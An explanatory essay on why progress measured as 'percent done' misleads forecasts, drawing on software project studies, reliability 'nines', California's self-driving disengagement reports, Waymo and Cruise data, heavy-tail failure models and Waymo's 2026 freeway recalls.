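# Why the last few percent of a problem mislead progress forecasts

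## What "percent done" measures

Percent done is the share of a fixed total that someone has completed, solved or explained, by some chosen measure. Project managers use it to predict when a building or a program will be ready, and technology forecasters apply it to problems as different as driving a car, reading the human genome and testing an AI system for safety. Both usually extrapolate in a straight line, so if the first 90 percent took nine months, they expect the remaining 10 percent to take one more. That works only if whatever the measure counts as unfinished resembles the work already done.

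In engineering projects, the percentage of work reported done is often a poor guide to the time remaining. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that reach about 90 percent on schedule, stall, and finish after about twice the planned time. A chip project they call Rattlesnake was planned to take 34 weeks. At week 34 the team had apparently completed 79 percent of the work. At that rate they would have finished in week 43, but they finished in week 81. A senior manager at one company told the researchers that its products took on average 225 percent of the projected time, with a standard deviation of 85 percent, so the company could predict a finish "plus or minus a project".

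Programmers had joked about this for years. In his September 1985 column, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, Jon Bentley printed a rule from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs that the first 90 percent of a program takes 90 percent of the development time and the last 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". Bentley called it the Rule of Credibility, but it is better known as the *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, its name in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. The two figures add up to 180 percent of the planned time, close to the doubling that Ford and Sterman describe.

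Brooks (1975) wrote in *Hatching a Catastrophe*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, that coding is "90 percent finished" for half of the total coding time and that debugging is "99 percent complete" most of the time. Armour, in *How We Build Things*, a column in Communications of the ACM, describes programmers who answer "about 90%" week after week and then, as they grow more embarrassed, start halving the remaining distance, reporting 95 percent, then 97.5, then 98.75.

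### Four things a percentage can count

"Percent done" can measure the items finished, how often those items are used, the effort spent, or the value delivered. People seldom say which they mean, and the four percentages can differ widely for the same project.

Suppose an insurer wants software that settles ten kinds of claim. The programmers have finished eight, including cracked windscreens and lost luggage, but not house fires or long-term injuries. By items, the project is 80 percent done. The eight finished kinds make up 97 of every 100 claims that arrive, so by occurrence it is 97 percent done. Each finished kind took five days to program and each remaining kind will take thirty, so by effort it is 40 percent done, or 40 days out of 100. The common kinds pay out an average of $500 per claim and the two rare ones $50,000. If the insurer values correct handling in proportion to the money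 at stake, the project is about 24 percent done by value.

All four figures are correct. A manager who wants to know how many customers will still need a human clerk should use 97 percent, and one who has to hire programmers for the next quarter should use 40 percent. Only the effort figure bears directly on the finish date, but it is also the only one that nobody can read from the records, because its total includes sixty days of work that have not happened yet. Ford and Sterman suggest that where tasks are unequal, managers should count in units of what an experienced person gets done in an hour or a day. That is sensible, but somebody still has to guess the number of units in future tasks, so a percentage of effort depends on a forecast.

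Gaps this wide are common in software. Bentley had a 600-line program that took 14.6 hours to run, of which 66 lines accounted for 13.6 hours and just three lines for 11. A programmer who had sped up only those 66 lines would have dealt with 11 percent of the code but 93 percent of the running time. In another of the column's rules, Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that less than 10 percent of a system's code serves its ostensible purpose, and that the rest handles input, data checks and other housekeeping. A demonstration built from that tenth could look nearly finished with most of the code still unwritten. Value can also arrive all at once, as with a bridge, which carries no traffic when it is 90 percent built.

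### Why the remainder is harder than the average

A straight-line projection can be badly wrong even when the count is honest and the total is known. Suppose a job has 100 items, of which 90 take one day each and 10 take thirty days each, for a total of 390 days of work. Someone who does the short items first will truthfully report on day 90 that the job is 90 percent complete. A straight-line projection then puts the finish at day 100, but the job ends on day 390 because the first 90 items were only 23 percent of the work.

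If the items are done in random order instead, the finished ones are a fair sample of the whole, so the projection is on average the correct 390 days, however many items are finished. After 90 items, for instance, the worker will on average have done 81 short ones and nine long ones. These take 81 + 270 = 351 days, and 351 divided by 0.9 is 390. A single projection can still miss. If two long items remain among the last ten, the projection is day 358, and if none remain it is day 422. Early projections can miss by much more. About one random order in three begins with ten short items, and a worker who extrapolated from those would again expect to finish on day 100.

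Doing the long items first produces the opposite error. On day 300 the worker has finished 10 of the 100 items and projects a finish on day 3,000, although only 90 days of work remain.

Only the order of work changes between these cases. The items and the measure stay the same. Doing the easy items first leaves the hard ones for last, so the pace of the finished part is a poor guide to the pace of the rest.

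This order can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose a worker who cannot tell long items from short ones gives each item one day before moving on to the next. After 100 days that worker has finished the 90 short items and projects day 111. The ten long items still need 29 days each, so the job ends on day 390, as before. Research often proceeds this way, because people try the methods they have on every open problem and solve the easy ones. The same sorting happens when difficulty varies smoothly. Marc Donner of IBM gave Bentley a programmer's version. Of Donner's bugs, 80 percent were syntax errors, 80 percent of the rest were trivial mistakes of logic, and 80 percent of what then remained were pointer errors (mistakes about where in memory something sits), which left 0.8 percent that he called hard.

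A team could try to avoid this problem by starting with the hard part. Al Schapira of Bell Labs gave Bentley that advice, because if the hard part is impossible, time spent on the easy part is wasted. Schapira also advised the opposite, because what looks like the easy part often turns out to be hard. The second rule is more worrying for a forecaster, because a team that tried to start with the hard items may have picked the wrong ones.

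### Other ways the figure misleads

Rattlesnake stalled because of rework, not the order of work. Tests of the first prototype chip revealed major problems that sent the team back to the design, and tests of the second prototype found more. The team had to redo much of the work it had counted as finished in the 79 percent. Ford and Sterman saw the same stall in a second chip project, Python, which was 73 percent complete at its deadline in week 39. Progress then fell from 1.8 to 0.9 percentage points a week, and the project ended in week 69.

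So a percentage can mislead in at least four further ways:

- The total may be unknown, as with self-driving cars, whose engineers met new kinds of situation only after the cars could handle the earlier ones.
- The measure may be faulty near the top, as when a test for AI systems has wrong answers in its key and even a perfect system would fall short of 100 percent.
- The pace of work may change, as when AI systems began to solve mathematics problems that had been open for decades.
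- The remainder may matter more than its size, as when the rarest failures of a system are also the most dangerous.

Some of these errors make forecasts too optimistic and others make them too pessimistic. An unknown total usually turns out larger than people thought, which makes the forecast too early. A new method can make it years too late. Faulty measures can cause either error. Undiscovered rework hides labour that somebody will have to do, while a wrong answer key makes a problem look unfinished when no real work is left. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), Steve Newman argues that the size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve them, so the end keeps moving further away, but that particular tasks may be solved unexpectedly quickly because they turn out not to need the full solution.

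In software, the usual problem seems to be that the total amount of work is unknown and progress is poorly measured. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to the combined effect of managers underestimating the job and not seeing progress well enough to measure it precisely. Jeff Atwood's post *On Our Project, We're Always 90% Done* gives an example, from a management handbook, of a developer who claims to be 99 percent done but expects three weeks of cleanup. The developer has no list of the remaining tasks, so the 99 percent is not a share of any known total. Armour thinks the problem is more basic than missing lists, because most of the work in software is finding out what one does not yet know. Asking a programmer how much is left therefore means asking how much they still have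 to discover.

Ford and Sterman's companion paper, *The Liar's Club* (2003), models teams that hide known rework from managers and colleagues, and finds that this makes the syndrome worse. Teams may also correct their estimates too late. Brooks cites studies of government contractors in which underestimates of an activity's length hardly changed until about three weeks before the scheduled end.

Armour also blames a change of pace built into the work. On this account, output follows a Rayleigh curve, which rises to a peak and then tails off, and a product that is 90 percent complete is only about halfway through its development time. The time remaining depends heavily on what level of completion counts as finished. If the pace peaks at time *p*, the share of work still undone at time *t* is exp(−*t*²/2*p*²). Doubling *t* raises that share to its fourth power, so a project with 0.1 of its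 work left will have 0.0001 left at twice its age. "Halfway" is therefore right if finished means 99.99 percent complete, but reaching 99 percent takes only about 41 percent longer than reaching 90 percent.

### Failure rate, nines and odds

Because of that dependence, engineers who run systems at high reliability tend to use other scales instead of percentages. One is the failure rate, which is the number of failures per attempt, per mile or per query. Another is the number of nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90 percent success is one nine and 99 percent is two. A third is the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.

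| Success rate | Failure rate | Nines | Odds of success | Downtime per year at this availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 36.5 days |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 | 99 to 1 | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 999 to 1 | 8.76 hours |

The last column follows the convention in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), a handbook on running large computer services. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate. In percentage points, the step from 99 to 99.9 is a tenth of the step from 90 to 99, yet each removes nine out of every ten failures. Everyday usage is looser. *Practical Monitoring* (Julian, 2017) describes 95 percent as "one and a half nines", though the formula gives 1.3.

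Odds are useful because they also work for systems that mostly fail. Going from 1 to 10 percent success barely moves the failure rate, but it multiplies the odds by 11. Going from 90 to 99 percent, or from 50 to about 92, also multiplies them by 11.

None of these scales shows how much work the next step will take. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that progress there was "a march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. If so, a product that needs five nines has had a fifth of the necessary work done when its demo works 90 percent of the time. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the same handbook, says that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Both are rules of thumb from experience, presented without measurements, so it would be a mistake to use either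 as a constant in a forecast.

Google's engineers are also willing to leave some failures unfixed. Someone using a phone that works 99 percent of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99 percent reliable from one that is 99.999 percent reliable. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth only $900 in revenue. But the engineers' response depends on the type of failure. If a fault in a contacts application stops profile pictures from loading, they would fix it soon. If a fault shows one user's private contacts to another, they would consider taking the whole service down, even if the number of errors were the same.

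## Self-driving cars and miles per disengagement

For about a decade, the best-known public measure of progress in self-driving cars was the number of miles a test car drove per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over during road testing. California has required companies to report disengagements since 2014, and every year journalists used the reports to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. Anyone who used this measure to forecast driverless taxis would have been badly wrong, even though it looks like a measure of how much of the driving problem remains.

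### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations rule *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* applies to a car with a test driver when the self-driving mode switches off because of a detected failure in the technology, or when safe operation requires the driver to take "immediate manual control". In a car without a driver, it covers deactivations required for the safety of the passengers or the public. Companies reported annually to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), giving the miles each car had driven each month and, for each disengagement, the type of road, who or what started it, and a plain description of the cause. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, reported 63 disengagements for 2017. The Robot Report lists 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 16 perception errors, 13 hardware faults, nine software faults, five wrong predictions of what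 other traffic would do, and one reckless road user.

Companies could leave a lot of driving out of the count. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), they did not have to include driving on private roads, in other states or in simulators. They could also leave out systems that need constant human supervision, which is why Tesla, whose customers use such a system, reported no test miles for 2020. The most important exemption here was for cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can sell driverless rides to the public.

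The companies decided when safety had "required" a takeover. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so they often do so when the car would have been fine. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, recommends in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that teams replay each event in a simulator to see whether the car would have driven on safely, drifted out of an empty lane, or hit someone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo ran such replays and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. It calculated that nine of its disengagements in 2016 would have ended in a collision, compared with 13 the year before. Other companies might report takeovers that Waymo would leave out.

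The DMV later described its rule more broadly than the rule's text does. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new regulations in 2026, it wrote that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. On that reading, Waymo had been reporting too few disengagements. The DMV and the companies may still not have agreed on what counted as a disengagement after more than ten years of annual reports.

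Critics distrusted the figure because the companies produced it, and the companies objected to outsiders using it to rank them. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project and later ran its rival Aurora, told Claims Journal in 2020 that the figure creates an "odd incentive", because safety drivers who know their disengagements are being counted may hesitate to take over. Kyle Vogt, the founder of General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, had just called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of these objections were valid and others "disingenuous", since the companies explained so little about each disengagement.

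The companies' objections to the metric also depended on their results. In February 2019, Waymo (2019) cited the halving of its disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were improving. A year later, it said that the metric offered no "relevant insights". *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that, a year after Vogt's remark, Cruise advertised having no reportable disengagements in the final quarter of 2020.

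### The figures from 2018 to 2025

Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | Waymo's test miles in California | Waymo's miles per disengagement | Cruise's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.2 million | 11,017 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 0.63 million | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 7,900 | about 42,000 |
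| 2023 | 4.9 million | 17,311 | no disengagements reported |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | 19,234 | company closed |

The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes an Uber ballot measure on liability. Citing DMV data, the group reports that Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles. It reports 60,682 miles per disengagement for Amazon's Zoox and 646 for Uber's partner Nuro, down from 2,044 in 2024. The DMV's own announcement gives only an industry total of more than 9 million test miles.

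Miles per disengagement depends on which test miles are counted. *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (The Robot Report, 2024) gives Waymo's 2023 figure as 17,311, which is 3.67 million miles with a safety driver divided by 212 disengagements. Adding Waymo's 1.19 million driverless test miles would raise it to about 22,900.

Some of the differences are probably chance. Waymo's narrow lead over Cruise in 2020 was based on 21 disengagements for Waymo and 27 for Cruise. If disengagements happen independently, Waymo's 21 are compatible with a true rate between one per 20,000 miles and one per 48,000, and Cruise's figure is well inside that range. Zoox's 2023 figure of 177,602 miles per disengagement was based on only four events.

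### A growing service and a flat score

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose by 75 percent from 2018 to 2025, reaching 19,234. The figure had almost doubled between 2017 and 2018, and a forecaster who extended that pace would have predicted more than 1.2 million by 2025. Yet the business changed far more than someone who knew the true 2025 figure in advance might have expected. In early 2020 Waymo was running a small service in suburban Phoenix for about 1,500 paying users, usually with a safety driver in the car. By the end of 2025, it had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

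Cruise had the better score in 2021, by a factor of more than five. Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* quotes an analyst at the research firm IDTechEx who called the company "certainly one to watch". On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, dragged her and pinned her until rescuers came. California regulators accused Cruise of misleading investigators about the crash, and the company lost its driverless permits. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the "considerable time and resources" needed to scale it, NBC Bay Area reported.

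For the reporting year that included the crash, Cruise reported more than two million driverless test miles and zero disengagements. The car may have been on an exempt service trip at the time, so the report was not necessarily false, but it would have given readers no warning. Cruise seems to have ended because of one severe failure, the way the company handled it, and the cost of expanding. A count of takeovers in testing doesn't measure any of these.

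### Where the easy miles went

Waymo's score probably stayed flat mainly because the company kept moving its easiest driving out of the count. Suppose a company tests in quiet suburbs, where its cars go 50,000 miles per disengagement, and in a dense city centre, where they go 5,000. If 90 percent of its test miles are in the suburbs, its published figure is about 26,000. The next year the cars go twice as far between disengagements in both places, and the company opens a driverless service in the suburbs. Its suburban miles now fall under a deployment permit and drop out of the report. All the remaining testing is in the city centre, so the published figure falls to 10,000 despite the improvement.

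When people do the easy items in a job first, progress slows near the end, but the finished items still count toward the total. In miles per disengagement, the driving a company has mastered drops out as testing moves to harder places, so the average keeps describing what the company has not yet mastered. Waymo wrote in its 2019 post that it looked for places that challenged its cars and that disengagements "will occur" as it entered new territory.

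A lot of driving is missing from the reported test miles. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi data, lists 3.48 million service miles in California for January 2025 alone, more than all of Waymo's reported test miles for that year. Test miles across all companies fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) gives Waymo's shift from testing to paid service as the likely cause.

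It is harder to establish how much of the flat score this explains. Waymo's worst year was 2021, when its disengagements rose from 21 to 292. The company blamed a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-Pace, according to Hawkins in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. The IDTechEx analyst blamed the move into San Francisco, with its cyclists, pedestrians and dense traffic. Templeton notes in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that both changes came at once, so outsiders cannot separate their effects. To settle the question, Waymo would have to drive its current cars on its 2018 routes and publish the result.

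California dropped the measure when the DMV's new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV wrote that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report system failures that make a test driver take over, driverless cars that get stuck, hard braking and crashes. The February 2026 proposal defined hard braking by instrument readings, such as a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, which gives companies less discretion over what counts. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) also extends mileage reports to commercial service, which the old figure excluded.

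### What forecasters expected

Public forecasts from the second half of the 2010s were mostly too early. In a 2015 TED talk, Urmson, then at Google, said that his eleven-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. That implied a deadline of late 2019. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, so he was only about a year off on the technology, but the service covered only part of the Phoenix area, and teenagers nearly everywhere else still needed a licence. Urmson based his forecast on Google's test driving. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in ride-hailing service by 2021. It had a development plan and stakes in sensor and mapping companies, but no comparable driving record, and the car never went into service.

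Tesla first promised a fully self-driving version of its Autopilot software by the end of 2019, then moved the date to the end of 2020. It based its case on the data it collected from customers' cars around the world. For 2019, it reported only one autonomous test drive to California, a 12-mile trip around Palo Alto without a disengagement. Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with human supervisors and a fleet of 10 to 12 cars.

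Press coverage was sometimes more optimistic than the companies. A 2016 New York Times article opened with "Autonomous cars have arrived" and cited billions in investment and the test cars in American cities. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the article alongside an interview from that year in which he said driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. His reason was that machine learning works well only where the world resembles the training data, so good results on common roads are weak evidence about rare situations.

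Marcus was right about the delay, and his reasoning was better than that of most of the optimists. But in 2023 he wrote that there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because every one had a safety driver or someone remote who could help, and that nobody knew how to build one that could handle unusual events. Remote staff still help robotaxis, so the first claim may hold under a strict definition of self-driving. The second looks much too pessimistic after what Waymo did in the next three years. Templeton was more optimistic in 2022, when he compared the disengagement figures with human accident rates and judged several teams ready to deploy. Waymo later expanded, but Cruise was off the road within two years.

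### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It has a service in 15 American metropolitan areas and is preparing to add about a dozen more cities (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

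Mileage has grown much faster than a linear projection from the early years. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. Its driverless total rose from about 171 million miles at the end of 2025 to 270 million at the end of June 2026, so more than a third of the total came in those six months.

Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total includes human-supervised rides or testing before paid rides began. If it does, the total is not comparable with Waymo's driverless miles. A crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 cars in Tesla's fleet, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

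Waymo argues that progress on Tesla's route can make full autonomy look closer than it is. In a list of lessons published in August 2026, it called turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in making this argument. Tesla's fleet has grown about a hundredfold in a year and a half, though it started with a dozen cars.

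### The crash record

Once a service has driven tens of millions of miles, crashes measure its safety more directly than takeovers do. Waymo's latest comparison, published in September 2026, covers 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

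The size of Waymo's apparent advantage depends on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 185 crashes for its cars and 1,026 for human drivers, or one per 1.5 million miles against one per 263,000. Templeton's rough figure for all American roads was one injury accident per 1.5 million miles, which would make Waymo no better than the average driver. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its cars work mainly in cities, where there is more to hit, and because it has to report small crashes that ordinary drivers often do not. Still, the two benchmarks for human driving differ by a factor of about six, which is a good reason to want an independent calculation.

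Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers and published the result as *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. They used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, after removing hundreds of duplicates. They warn that raw reports make driverless cars look worse than they are, since even a light knock can break an expensive sensor and push the cost of the damage over the reporting threshold.

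Critics mostly question how open the companies are. Hawkins reported in March 2026 that some safety advocates object to the way Waymo presents its technology to the public. The San Francisco authority counted 681 reported collisions involving autonomous vehicles in the city between July 2021 and May 2025, but it could not calculate a collision rate because mileage data was not public. Companies had also blacked out much of the data they sent to the state's utilities commission, which licenses passenger services. The authority says these gaps prevent city officials from assessing the cars' safety objectively.

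Deaths are even harder to compare. Templeton's figures give human drivers in the United States roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, so they would have had three or four in the distance Waymo has covered. That is too few for a precise comparison. The policy institute RAND has estimated that it could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to prove how safe a driverless car is in terms of deaths.

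## Why fixing observed driving failures may barely lower the failure rate

Companies improve self-driving cars largely by driving them, recording what goes wrong and fixing it. Each fix removes one kind of failure, so its value depends on how often that kind would have recurred. If a few dozen kinds cause all the failures, a company can fix them all, but if the failures come from a heavy tail, in which a great many kinds are each very rare, it can fix every kind it has seen and hardly change the failure rate.

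### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, compared two imaginary fleets in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. Each fleet meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Each company drives its fleet a billion test miles, meets about 1,000 surprises, and fixes every kind it has seen.

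In the first fleet, each kind of surprise has come up about ten times. The chance that a particular kind has never come up is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the company has almost certainly found all 100 kinds and the fleet is nearly free of surprises. In the second fleet, the 1,000 surprises belong to about 995 different kinds, which is 1 percent of the total. The other 99 percent remain, so the fleet has improved only from 1 million miles per surprise to 1.01 million. To halve its failure rate, the company would have to drive about 69 billion miles, even if every fix worked and none caused a new problem.

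A real fleet probably has both common and rare kinds of surprises. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as before. After a billion miles, the company has fixed the common kinds and doubled the distance between surprises to 2.02 million miles. The second billion would raise that distance only to 2.04 million, which is less than a forecaster might expect after the first.

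Driving could plausibly go wrong in 100,000 ways. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that the trouble often comes from unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A hundred ordinary features of a street can form 161,700 combinations of three. Most of these are surely harmless, but a company can't easily tell in advance which ones aren't.

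The example shows what a heavy tail would do, but it doesn't show that driving has one. In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that applied the idea to the real world. His blog post that year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, said that such a tail could defeat a simple "drive/fail/fix" process, and that cars would also need a way to detect when they faced a surprise.

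### How to tell which fleet one has

Both fleets start with the same failure rate, but we can distinguish them by counting repeated failures. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *N*₁ of the *N* events in a log are of a kind that appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is *N*₁/*N*.

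Each of the *N*₁ single events is the only one of its kind in the log. So *N*₁/*N* is the share of events that would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next event will also come after all the others have been seen, so the chance that it is of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*.

These are the expected numbers for Koopman's two fleets, rounded, if nobody fixes anything until the test is over:

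| Test miles | Surprises so far | Of a kind seen once, first fleet | Of a kind seen once, second fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

The two fleets look alike after 10 million miles, but the company could easily tell which one it had after 100 million, a tenth of the test. It would typically see its first repeat at about the 13th surprise in the first fleet and about the 400th in the second.

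Dividing the same count, *N*₁, by the miles driven gives the failure rate that will remain once the company has fixed every kind of failure it has seen. The company can calculate this without knowing how many kinds exist. For the second fleet, the rate is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million, which is Koopman's figure.

The log has to come from one unchanged version of the software. If engineers fix each kind of failure as soon as it appears, no kind appears twice, and even the first fleet looks like the second. Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same kind. Almost every event is a repeat under a label as broad as "perception error", but a detailed enough description makes every event unique. A sensible rule might be to group two events if one fix would have prevented both. Public data are rarely detailed enough to apply this rule. For instance, Waymo reported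 only six broad causes for its 63 disengagements in 2017.

### How many clean miles are enough

A company can also ignore the kinds of failure and count how far its cars go without any. If the true failure rate is *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. So after zero failures in *n* miles, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The same rule works for queries, flights or any other independent trials.

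The 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety* applied this to deaths, using an American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

The researchers called driving that far before releasing the cars to the public "an impossible proposition" in the study's abstract, which Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Waymo's driverless cars had covered almost that distance by mid-2026, but they drove most of it after the company started selling rides.

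In a 2018 talk, Koopman gave a similar rule of testing for three to ten times the distance at which one expects a mishap. For one critical mishap per 100 million miles, he used the upper end to get a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

These calculations assume a constant failure rate. Waymo changes its software often, so miles driven with an old version are only partial evidence about the current one.

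### The cost of each nine

Karpathy's "march of nines" measures progress in work instead of miles. "Every single nine is a constant amount of work," he told Patel in 2025. His evidence was his time at Tesla, and he guessed that the team there had got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years. At that pace, the four more nines needed to go from 90 percent to 99.999 percent would take seven to ten years. Karpathy had himself been too optimistic in about 2014, when a friend at Waymo's predecessor gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto and he thought the technology was very close.

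Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of miles, that number may be too large to be practical. In Koopman's first fleet, each nine takes about 230 million miles of driving and fixing, and in the second it takes 230 billion.

Each additional nine of reliability may also take more effort than the last. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, derive a steep increase for a simple neural network. In their set-up, the common situations have two right answers, such as merging left or right, but the training data record only one, picked at random. The network therefore keeps getting small random corrections even after it has learned the common situations, and these disturb what it is learning about the rare ones.

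The derivation uses five symbols:

- *T* is the number of training examples the network has seen.
- *pᵢ* is the probability that an example is rare case number *i*.
- *d* is the number of dimensions of the input.
- *β* is the tail exponent. The probability *pᵢ* is proportional to *i*^(−*β*), so a smaller *β* means a heavier tail.
- *ε* is the combined probability of all the rare cases that the network has not yet learned.

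Rare case *i* appears about *pᵢT* times, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction, so the signal grows in proportion to *pᵢT*. The random corrections partly cancel, so their total effect grows only as √(*T*/*d*). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *pᵢ*√(*Td*). The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires *T* to be at least about 1/(*dpᵢ*²). A case ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much data.

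If the network has learned every case more common than case *i*, the remaining probability is *ε* ≈ *i*^(1−*β*), ignoring constants. Solving for *i* and substituting gives *T* ≳ 1/(*dε*^(2*β*/(*β*−1))). For *β* = 2, the exponent is 4, so each nine takes 10,000 times as much data as the one before. With the same tail, a company that could fix each case the first time it appeared would need only about 100 times as many miles for each nine, so the rest of the increase comes from the noise.

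The result is for a network with a single hidden layer. The article conjectures, but doesn't show, that deeper networks do even worse. It also assumes that the network sees each case as often as it occurs in the data. Developers can repeat rare examples or simulate new ones, which raises *pᵢ* and might avoid much of the problem. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the article closes with a link to the company's own way around the problem. The article argues against end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to drive by imitating recorded drivers, but accepts that this approach could still work.

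### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo's recent recalls partly test these ideas. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo began updating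 the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

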